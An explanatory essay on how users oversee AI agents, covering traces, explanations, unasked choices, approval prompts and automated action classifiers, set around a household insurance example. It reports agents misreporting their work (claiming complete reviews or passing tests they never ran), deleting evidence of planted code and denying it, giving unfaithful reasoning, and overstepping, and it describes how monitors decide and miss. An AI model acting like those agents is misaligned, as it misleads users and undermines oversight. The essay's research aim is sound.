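A trace usually combines a log with the model's own explanations. The harness, the software that runs the tools, logs each tool call and its result. The model's explanations include its reasoning along the way, its closing report, and its answers to later questions such as "Why did you pick this one?" Because the model does not write the log, users can check the explanations against it.

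| What the household wants to know | Where it can look |
|---|---|
| Did the assistant visit the insurer's site? | The log |
| Whom did it pay? | The log, if it includes the recipient |
| Did it read the whole policy? | The log, which shows what text it received but not what it made of it |
| Why did it prefer this policy? | The model's explanation, which may be wrong |

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared what agents had read with what they said they had read. They asked agents built on 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, to review sets of files that fitted easily within the context window. The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. By that standard, the agent left at least one file unread in 68% of the 1,140 runs. In just over half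 of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything. In more than a quarter it didn't mention the gap, and in only a fifth did it admit to one.

Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects that the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted to a gap in their review missed 77%, but their users at least had a warning. These rates shouldn't be applied to everyday tasks, because the researchers chose demanding reviews when simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, and newer models have since come out.

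False reports also turn up in ordinary work. In one of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined, an agent reported "All tests pass", but its log contained only searches through the test files and no test run. It is unclear how common this is, because the model they used to judge such claims agreed poorly with a human coder. They have better evidence that the further an agent departed from its original plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. This could easily mislead a user who had approved the plan, because the report would seem to confirm that the agent had followed it.

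A report that omits many of the agent's actions is also a weak warning sign. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the report had left out only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

Logs can be incomplete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that the minimum record in one draft internet standard includes the requested action but not details such as its recipient. From such a log, the household could confirm that a payment took place but not who received it. An agent may also be able to tamper with the evidence. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents ran planted code, knowingly or not, in 62 trials. The agents showed awareness of the risk at some point in 46 of these trials, but their final reports mentioned a security problem in only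 13. Some agents deleted or overwrote the file that showed the code had run, and some reports denied that it had. Only independent logs could establish what had happened. A log is useful in such cases only if the harness stores it where the agent can't change it.

Even a perfect log can't show why the assistant preferred one policy to another. For that, users depend on the model's explanation, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested how far such explanations can be trusted. Young added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a sign that the user favoured a particular answer, and gave them to 12 open-weight models. When a hint changed a model's answer, its reasoning acknowledged the hint between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of their answers. Many products show just the answer,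 perhaps with a summary of the thinking, so users may miss acknowledgements that appear only in the full thinking text. Young also cites a 2025 test in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

These are artificial hints in exam questions, and the rates depend a good deal on how researchers classify the text. Some written reasoning also affects the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested this by removing individual steps. For OpenAI's o4-mini, 74% to 88% of the steps were necessary to the answer on five of six tasks, while most of the steps written by general-purpose models were unnecessary. But even if every written step matters, the reasoning may omit something else that influenced the model.

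Users have difficulty telling a faithful explanation from one that is merely satisfying. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether what they saw had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 57% of the time when shown the model's actual reasoning, and 83% of the time when shown a one-sided argument that a different model had written afterwards.

A better test of an explanation is whether it correctly predicts what the model will do when something changes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that runs such tests automatically. In one case, the model Gemma misdescribed the range of numbers a short piece of code could produce. The suspected cause was the names "max" and "min" in the code, which suggest the ends of a range, although "max" wasn't the highest number the code could produce. With neutral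 names, the number of wrong responses fell from 26 of 30 to one of 30. The researchers treat these measured changes as solid evidence, but warn that many of the explanations based on them are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

An interface could offer users a simple version of this test. The household could switch off the saved note about cheap options and ask for a new recommendation from the same quotes. If the assistant then picked a different policy, the note had probably influenced the original choice, even if the assistant had given another reason. One rerun would be weak evidence because a model's answers vary between attempts, but a computer could do several before the payment without taking much of the household's time.

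### What a record must show besides the steps

A list of steps, however accurate, leaves out much of what a user needs to judge a result. For the insurance renewal, a more useful record might look like this:

| Entry | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers water damage | Requirement not met | The policy's list of exclusions |
| Cover starts before the old policy ends | Requirement met | The dates in both policies |
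| Price matters more than cover | Assumption | A saved note from a flight booking |
| A quote from every insurer | Not found for one | A page asking the customer to phone |

The assistant can list many of the requirements before it starts, but assumptions often arise only as it works. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies praised the list of assumptions, partly because it suggested other paths the agent could have taken. They also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and not found. One participant preferred the specification because the other displays made the agent seem confident even when it hadn't found what it needed.

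A tick next to a requirement is weak evidence if it only repeats the model's claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, and marking claims that have no such action in the log. "All tests pass" would then carry a warning unless the log contained a test run. The harness could also count some things itself, such as how many of the requested files the agent had opened, so users wouldn't have to rely on the agent's count. Mittal and colleagues recommend similar evidence from outside the model, such as screenshots or short replays.

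Software can count the pages an assistant opened, but judging whether the assistant looked in the right places is much harder. In the study of the combined interface, every participant felt that the agent hadn't been thorough enough on at least one task. One participant could check individual facts but had to trust that the search was complete.

The list of requirements can also have gaps, just as the subtasks for spotting deception in Xu and colleagues' experiment left out the AI's own behaviour. People also change their minds about what they want once they see the options. Three participants disagreed with the assumptions they saw and would have changed them, but the interface only let them read the list.

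## Showing users the choices an assistant makes for them

The household never said whether price mattered more than cover, or whether it was willing to leave its current insurer. The assistant had to settle both questions to finish the job. These are unasked choices, meaning decisions an assistant makes because the request left them open.

An accurate trace might not reveal either one. It would list the searches, the quotes and the payment, but it would not list leaving the current insurer as a separate step, because that happened when the assistant picked the cheapest offer. A line such as "Sorted offers by price" is true and looks routine, but it doesn't show what sorting another way would have led to. Checking the answer doesn't help much either, because the policy meets every requirement in the request.

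Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Path Maps*, call a result task-valid but not user-valid when it satisfies the task as stated but doesn't suit the person who asked. In their example, a teacher asks an agent what aquarium tickets would cost for 50 children and six adults. The teacher checks the price against the aquarium's website and tells the agent to buy the tickets. The teacher has to pay a surcharge on arrival because the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state.

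The teacher had mentioned the children's ages, expecting them to affect the price, but hadn't thought of residency. According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people often leave out what seems obvious to them, even when an assistant could reasonably interpret the request in several ways. They are then unlikely to look for the omission when they check the result.

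An assistant could bring these choices to the user before it starts, while it works, or once it has a result.

### Asking questions first

When a request is incomplete, an agent can ask a question, state an assumption and carry on, or answer as if nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses into these three categories. The household's assistant answered as if nothing were missing. Stating an assumption takes up less of the user's time than asking a question, but the agent may have based all its work on the assumption before the user reads it.

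The rule for when a check pays can be adapted to questions. Asking is worthwhile when

m × L > c

where m is the chance that the assistant would guess wrongly, L is the loss from a wrong guess, and c is the cost of answering. Suppose a question takes $1 worth of the household's time. If there is a 30% chance that the assistant is wrong about water damage, and a wrong guess would cost the household $200 on average, asking saves $60. The assistant may be even less sure whether the household would like to pay monthly or yearly. But if a wrong guess there costs only $1, a 50% chance of error isn't enough to justify the question.

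An assistant therefore has to judge how much a choice matters as well as how uncertain it is. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model rate from 0 to 1 how much a request leaves open. A rating of 0.5 means the user probably has an unstated preference about at least one choice. The model has to ask for clarification once its rating reaches a set threshold. The scale mainly measures how much is left open, so the model could ask about the payment schedule as easily as about the water cover.

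Agents can ask users too few questions or too many. *AM-Bench* (2026) found that agents rarely asked for clarification when it was unclear what they were allowed to do. It advises users to state in advance which data an agent may read, which operations it may perform and which changes need approval, but it did not test this advice.

*From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) describes agents that turned engineers' written briefs into instructions for software that works out where the material in a part should go. When the researchers let the main agent ask questions, it corrected all six of its remaining misreadings without spoiling any correct result. But it also asked 45 questions about briefs that already stated everything. The researchers then let it ask only about items it had labelled as assumptions. The needless questions stopped, but the agent got three fewer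 results right because it didn't ask about some of the items it had labelled.

The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it decides when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked questions in response to 85.6% of the vague instructions in a test set. Its decision whether to ask was correct 84% of the time across vague and complete instructions. Some other methods asked roughly as often but were much worse at telling the two kinds of instruction apart.

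Extra questions can also make the work worse. In programming tasks, according to *Asking What Matters* (2026), they can fill the model's context with irrelevant or unusable information. Questions also help only if the user can answer them. The household can say whether it wants water cover, but it probably can't say which of two standard exclusion clauses it would accept.

Some questions, like the one about the roof's age, can't come first because the assistant doesn't yet know to ask them. But a late answer about the roof would mean requesting every quote again. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that earlier methods for deciding when to ask generally assume an answer is equally useful at any point in the task.

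An assistant can keep working while it waits for an answer, though. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models one person who has several agents running and is only sometimes available. In this model, an agent that has submitted a question can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer and search existing records. If it finds the answer itself, it withdraws the question. The insurance assistant could have gathered offers with and without water cover while it waited for a reply.

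### Reviewing a plan

A plan shows the user several choices at once. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used an agent for six everyday tasks of varying risk, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time in a simulated environment. Users could get involved at both stages.

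Users' involvement helped when the plan was flawed or the agent made a mistake in carrying it out, but in some tasks users made the plan worse. Getting involved also took a lot of mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. It didn't make them better at judging when to trust the outcome. He and colleagues suggest this may be because a wrong plan can look plausible.

A plan, like a trace, can hide a choice the assistant made without asking. For the insurance renewal, a sensible plan might be to find the current offer, collect four more quotes, choose the best one and pay. The household could approve every step without noticing that the assistant took "best" to mean "cheapest". The list of assumptions in OpenAI's example of a trip to London is more useful here because it includes the choices themselves.

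### Making users think before they accept

Users may also approve a plan without reading it properly. Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent this by making people think for themselves before they can accept an output. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to work through a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to decisions made with AI.

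The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions, a quarter of which were wrong. Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. The forcing designs made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to replace.

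| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

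The last row of the table is less encouraging. People using the forcing designs did much better when the AI was wrong but hardly better overall, so they must have done worse when it was right. The averages imply that they were correct about 67% of the time then, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the forcing designs would lower their overall accuracy slightly, from about 66% to 63%. This is a rough calculation from small differences, but it suggests that cognitive forcing suits decisions where the AI is often wrong or a mistake is especially serious.

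Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The average ratings show this fairly weakly. People found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64) but were almost as willing to use them often (3.62 against 3.78, not a significant difference). The clearer evidence is that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong.

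Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) applied cognitive forcing to plans. Their 214 participants did five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a meeting. For each task they saw a plan and a draft based on it, both of which the researchers had prepared with the model GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a planted fault: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first look, each group did something different before giving its final verdict:

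- One group clicked a button marked "Proceed".
- One chose a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it, with multiple-choice answers to help.
- One chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- One did both exercises.

The exercise about assumptions had the lowest rate of overreliance, but the rate was significantly lower only when compared with the "what if" exercise, which had the highest. Neither exercise differed significantly from simply clicking "Proceed", although the abstract describes the assumptions exercise as the most effective at reducing overreliance.

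A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between tasks and people, seems to contradict the abstract. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the group that clicked the button. The researchers may have coded the outcome backwards in this analysis, since it also gives higher accuracy for tasks with planted faults than for the other tasks, the reverse of the raw figures. If so, the assumptions exercise probably did help. As published, though, the experiment is weak evidence that either exercise works better than a plain button.

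The experiment also measured whether people caught faults in a plan, which isn't the same as noticing a choice they would have made differently. Separate interviews with 12 people came closer to showing the latter. While working through the assumptions, one of them noticed that the plan prioritized one group's point of view, although the task hadn't called for it. Five of the 12 had focused on the draft instead of the plan until the exercises prompted them to return to the plan. Many users may therefore skip a plan if the assistant merely displays it.

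### Decision cards while the agent works

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes Sidecar, a prototype meant to make use of the minute or two that people spend waiting for an agent. Sidecar is a browser extension that adds a second chat window next to the agent's. A separate model follows the agent's reasoning, code and output as they appear, and writes two kinds of card. Decision cards describe choices the agent made that the user didn't specify, such as a page layout or a formula for calculating quantities, and link to the evidence. Explore cards suggest ideas the user might want to try next. Sidecar can't change the agent's work, so a user who dislikes a choice has to stop the agent or send it a new instruction.

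The researchers tested Sidecar with 16 employees of a large technology company. Half of them made short promotional videos, and the other half built small web tools, such as one for deciding who brings which dish to a shared meal. Each person did one task with Sidecar and one without, and the task descriptions were deliberately vague.

| Measure | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting time spent on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
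| Attention felt fragmented (1 to 7) | 6 | 3 |
| Felt involved in what the AI was doing (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5 |
| Considered alternatives they wouldn't have thought of (1 to 7) | 4 | 6 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 5 |

The ratings are medians, and all four differences were statistically significant. But the comparison was with no support, so the chat window or the explore cards could have produced the benefits as much as the decision cards. Five participants said their interest was partly due to novelty. The ratings also don't measure whether people ended up with a video or a tool closer to what they wanted.

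The interviews provide more direct evidence about choices the agent made without asking. While the agent was still working, six participants discovered decisions they didn't want. One said that Sidecar revealed "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about". Another interrupted the agent because of a card about a departure from the original request. One participant working without Sidecar didn't understand what the agent was building until the finished screen appeared.

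It is hard to decide which choices to show on cards. A designer with no background in programming received cards about an algorithm, the kind of detail she had meant to leave to the agent. She would have preferred to know where it got its spacing and font. Another participant was comfortable thinking one step ahead but kept getting new suggestions while still following up the last one. Participants opened 45 of the 112 cards they received and explicitly dismissed only five. They could ignore a card without clicking anything, which several appreciated, but this makes an important choice as easy to ignore as a trivial one.

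Cards also work only if the user sees them in time. In the insurance example, a card reading "Comparing offers by price alone" would have been enough to alert the household. But the assistant might compare the offers and pay within seconds, and nobody may be looking at the screen. In that case, the card can't protect the household unless the harness also holds the payment.

### Showing the paths not taken

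The third possibility is to let the agent finish and then show what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues call a display of this kind an Agentic Path Map. For the insurance renewal, it could be very simple:

| If the household wants | The assistant would pick | Price | Water damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lowest price | A new insurer | $980 | Not covered |
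| The lowest price for the same cover | A different new insurer | $1,090 | Covered |
| To stay where it is | The current insurer | $1,260 | Covered |

The table shows the household what each choice would lead to, so the household doesn't need to have thought of water damage in advance. The assistant already has all three offers, so producing the table takes almost no extra work, but the table has to appear before the payment.

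Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on data analysis, where defensible methods can give very different answers. Their 48 participants, who knew some statistics but weren't experts, considered whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chances of winning a fight. For each question, participants gave an estimate, looked at results they understood to be AI-generated, and gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was the highest or lowest available. For the other they saw three or nine analyses side by side, along with the choices behind each.

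The main measure was the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (result shown − first estimate)

Someone who starts at 2, sees a result of 10 and finishes at 6 has a weight of (6 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the result, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. When there were several analyses, the researchers calculated the weight using the extreme result the person had moved towards.

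When people saw several analyses, they gave extreme results about 0.28 less weight (interval 0.15 to 0.41), and their final estimates were closer to the median of all the available analyses. The paper calls the difference a fall in overreliance, but neither question had a known right answer, so "a fall in deference" describes it better.

The extra information added about 138 seconds to review time (103 to 173). People found the material more complex and its presentation more demanding. They also reported slightly more of the effort that helps learning, but the interval for that difference includes zero. About two-thirds preferred the display with several analyses.

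Some of the benefit comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The single result was an extreme one, while an ordinary agent might have produced something near the middle, and both the three-analysis and nine-analysis displays included the median. Human experts had also written the analyses. An agent that generated its own alternatives might leave out the one that mattered, or include some that no expert would defend.

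Nine paths were not clearly better than three. With nine, people gave extreme results 0.08 less weight and took 26 seconds longer, but the intervals for these and every other measure include zero. Only 24 people saw each version, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Until there is better evidence, three seems sensible, since it takes less work to produce and read.

Participants rarely came up with alternatives on their own. When the researchers asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific change to the analysis, and another ten spoke generally of adjusting the model or the variables. This fits with the trial in which analysts mostly adopted the agent's favoured method, and it is a good reason not to rely on users to ask what else the assistant could have done.

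However, a list of alternatives also lets users pick the result they like. One participant dealt with the conflicting analyses by choosing the one that best matched their existing beliefs. Two others mentioned p-hacking, the practice of running many analyses and reporting whichever gives the desired result. Choosing the outcome one likes is reasonable when buying insurance for oneself. It is a serious fault in an analyst whose client wants to know whether a service works, and that analyst would do better to report the whole range of results.

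### Changing how the assistant behaves

All these designs add something to the screen. An assistant could instead withhold its own preference until the user has given theirs, or present the strongest argument for each option and leave the choice to the user.

Buçinca and colleagues tested a version of the first idea in one of their forcing designs, which made people choose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion. The forcing designs as a group reduced overreliance, but this one had no significant advantage over a 30-second wait. The task had a best answer, so the result may not apply to matters of preference.

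In *Why This and Not That?*, Tarvirdians, Hung and Oertel (2026) looked at preferences more directly by having 62 people who faced a big life decision talk it through with an agent. The agent sorted what they said into feelings and values, practical circumstances, and past experience. Normally it would have steered the conversation towards whichever of these the person had covered least. In the study, it paused at those moments, described the imbalance, and asked the person why it might exist and what to discuss next, without ever revealing what it would have chosen.

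People chose the same direction as the agent in only 45.3% of 232 such moments. The most common reason they gave for an imbalance was that they had deliberately focused on what mattered most to them. In 19 moments that looked nearly identical to the agent, people gave eight different kinds of reason, from enjoying talking about their feelings to having no idea, so an agent that guessed the reason from the conversation alone would often have been wrong.

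The agent did not reveal its preference, so people can't have agreed with it out of deference. But Tarvirdians and colleagues did not compare it with an agent that steered silently, so it is unknown whether asking led to better conversations or decisions. People may also have invented some of their reasons on the spot.

Presenting the best case for each side is mostly a proposal, and none of the experiments described here tested it with an agent carrying out a task for its user. The closest evidence is Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam questions, where two-sided arguments had no clear effect on how many wrong answers people accepted. The order of the options could also matter, since people shown two possible answers in Xu and colleagues' experiment tended to fixate on the first. An assistant's preference could also unintentionally make its case for one side stronger.

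Both kinds of behaviour can be annoying. Someone who asks which of two insurance policies is better may have no view and want a straight answer. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to ask what the person cares about, rather than which policy they favour, and base its recommendation on the answer.

### Whether users get the saved effort back

People use assistants to save effort, but every design in this section takes some effort to use. Sidecar doubled the median rating for mental demand. Spending two extra minutes with a path map would not be worthwhile for a task that the agent finished in one minute.

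Many people seem willing to do some of this work. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of AI agents. In their written answers, participants often wanted the AI to do much of each task while they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. They were more willing to hand over communication and travel than matters of health. The situations were imagined, though, and people who want the final say may still approve whatever appears on the screen.

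If the household values its time at $30 an hour, 138 seconds of review costs $1.15, which is well worth it to discover that a policy leaves out water damage. But reviewing ten small tasks a day at that rate would take 23 minutes. The designs make sense for the few choices where people's preferences differ and a wrong guess has serious consequences, though it is difficult to get an assistant to recognise those choices.

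It is also unclear whether asking users first works better than showing them alternatives afterwards, since no study found so far compares the two. Asking first is probably better when the user already knows the answer and a wrong guess would waste a lot of work or lead to something irreversible. Showing alternatives should work better when people can't say what they want until they see the options, provided the agent can produce several results without much extra work. For example, the household might have answered "the cheapest" to a question about price, then changed its mind on seeing that the same cover cost only $110 more.

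An experiment could settle some of this by giving people the same vague task under both arrangements and recording the time they spent. Measuring whether the result suited them would be harder. Asking about preferences beforehand would prompt participants to think about things they would normally leave out. It would be better to show everyone the full set of options at the end, let them switch without penalty, and count how many did.

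## Asking for approval before each action

A table of alternatives helps the household only if someone reads it before the assistant pays. With a permission prompt, the harness holds the tool call until the user allows or refuses it. Many products add a button that also allows similar actions for the rest of the session or permanently.

Asking for approval before each action is useful because the user can see what the assistant is about to do, rather than what it later reports having done, and can stop it. This works whether the model has misread the request, got a fact wrong or is about to do more than the user wanted. Users also know things that software can't look up, such as that a folder called "old" holds the only copy of their wedding photos.

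How well approval works depends heavily on what the prompt shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 incident reports, found that users' review of actions played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the action. Prompts in programming tools usually show a command but not its effects. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains. Some products show only "Allow this action?" with no context, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

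A refusal also gives the model little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, describes someone who refused several requests and watched the agent continue another way. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary they had tried to set.

### Why people stop reading prompts

Suppose one approval prompt in a thousand is for an action that would cost the user $1,000, and careful reading catches half of these. Reading then saves an average of 50 cents per prompt, which is worth 30 seconds of a programmer's time at $60 an hour. If a command would take a minute to understand, approving it without careful reading is therefore reasonable, even though it looks careless.

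Few users do this calculation. After a hundred harmless actions, clicking to approve becomes a habit. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect this with psychological research on two kinds of thinking. Routine decisions encourage fast, automatic judgments, and people don't easily switch to slower, more careful thinking in the middle of a task. The next prompt also looks much like the earlier ones, so users have no cue to switch.

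Even developers who carefully review an agent's code seem to approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents, and 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference.

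Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. The data are self-reports from volunteers, who may not remember accurately what they click.

### What an approval rate leaves out

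Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Amazon's *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports that over one week of command-line sessions, Kiro, its programming agent, asked permission before 15.8% of tool calls, and users approved 97.1% of the requests. In 13.4% of sessions, users had switched approvals off from the start.

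A rate of 97% sounds like rubber-stamping, but careful users could produce it too. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions:

| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused (of 10) | Harmless actions refused (of 990) | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 20 | 97% | 100% |
| Careless | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

The approval rate isn't much help in judging a reviewer, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of these prompts. Overall accuracy isn't much help either, since someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against relying on accuracy for this reason. The important measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. It needs to be reported with the share of harmless actions refused, because a reviewer who refuses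 everything has a perfect catch rate.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, and suggests that they scrutinise plans more. This is plausible, since a plan is in ordinary language and usually comes before the work. But some of the 39% are probably requests for a revision, because Claude Code's option for turning down a plan, "No, keep planning", lets the user say what to change. A plan also involves more matters of taste than a command that runs a test. Neither figure measures how many bad plans or commands users let through.

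### A dangerous command in the middle of a session

To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage.

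Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the check allowed. The other numbers in this table follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
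| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone, and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

One might expect even inattentive people to catch more. If testers had refused 13.6% of the commands that the check missed, they would have caught about 16 of the 116, not six. Perhaps those commands were harder to recognise as dangerous. But the calculation applies to people who answer every prompt, and people who see only a few might do better.

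Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like fatigue, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers to begin with. Fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because testers approved more than four in five of the dangerous commands even early on.

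### How the automated check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the check examines:

1. Actions that only read or search go ahead, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later.
3. A separate model, called the classifier, examines everything else, including most system commands and web requests.

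The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it goes through the same information again, reasoning step by step. In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4%.

The second look also lets more harmful actions through. On 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second look could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

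The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or interfering with other people's work. It then checks whether an exception applies and whether the user authorised the action. For instance, if a user says "clean up old branches", the agent is not allowed to delete the copies on a shared server, since the user may have meant only the local ones.

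The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so they can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the tools' output, so it sometimes lacks information. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

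When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, has a similar check called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a safer default for programming agents. Codex works inside a sandbox, which sets fixed limits on which files it can change and whether it can use the network. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits stay the same. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions by itself, but OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* says that high-risk ones need sufficient authorisation from the user.

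Kiro's check, "Approve for me", can also refer uncertain cases to the user. Giri and Raina report that during a week of use inside Amazon, permission rules settled around 70% of actions. The other 30% went to the automated review, which handled about 97% of them without asking, sent about 2% to the user and blocked under 1%. The review therefore referred about 0.6% of all actions to users. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 15.8% of tool calls for which Kiro asked first in the earlier sessions, because those sessions involved other users and perhaps other kinds of work.

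With a check like this, users no longer see most actions in time to refuse them. They see the result, and the log if they open it. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to clarify the request, so users may be asked fewer questions. If the household's assistant worked this way, it might not ask whether water damage mattered or pause before paying.

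### Whether prompts have failed

The case against approval prompts goes beyond the trial. Many users had already silenced them with settings or broad rules, so for those users the realistic alternative to an automated check is no check. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. The percentages also don't show how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

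Willison (2026), an independent commentator, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the commands and wants more independent confirmation. Willison prefers running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Such a limit works however tired the user is. For example, a household that gives its assistant a payment card with a $50 limit doesn't have to notice a $980 payment in time to stop it.

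However, users may not set such limits even when they can. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a fictional assistant through 18 actions in a simulated day. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

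| How permission worked | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model chose which actions needed a prompt | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In Yan's experiment, the people who set their own rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Even for private data, where "never" would have blocked nothing they needed, only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They didn't know that when they set the rules, so choosing "ask" was understandable. The experiment shows that rules protect people only if they decide in advance whether an action is allowed.

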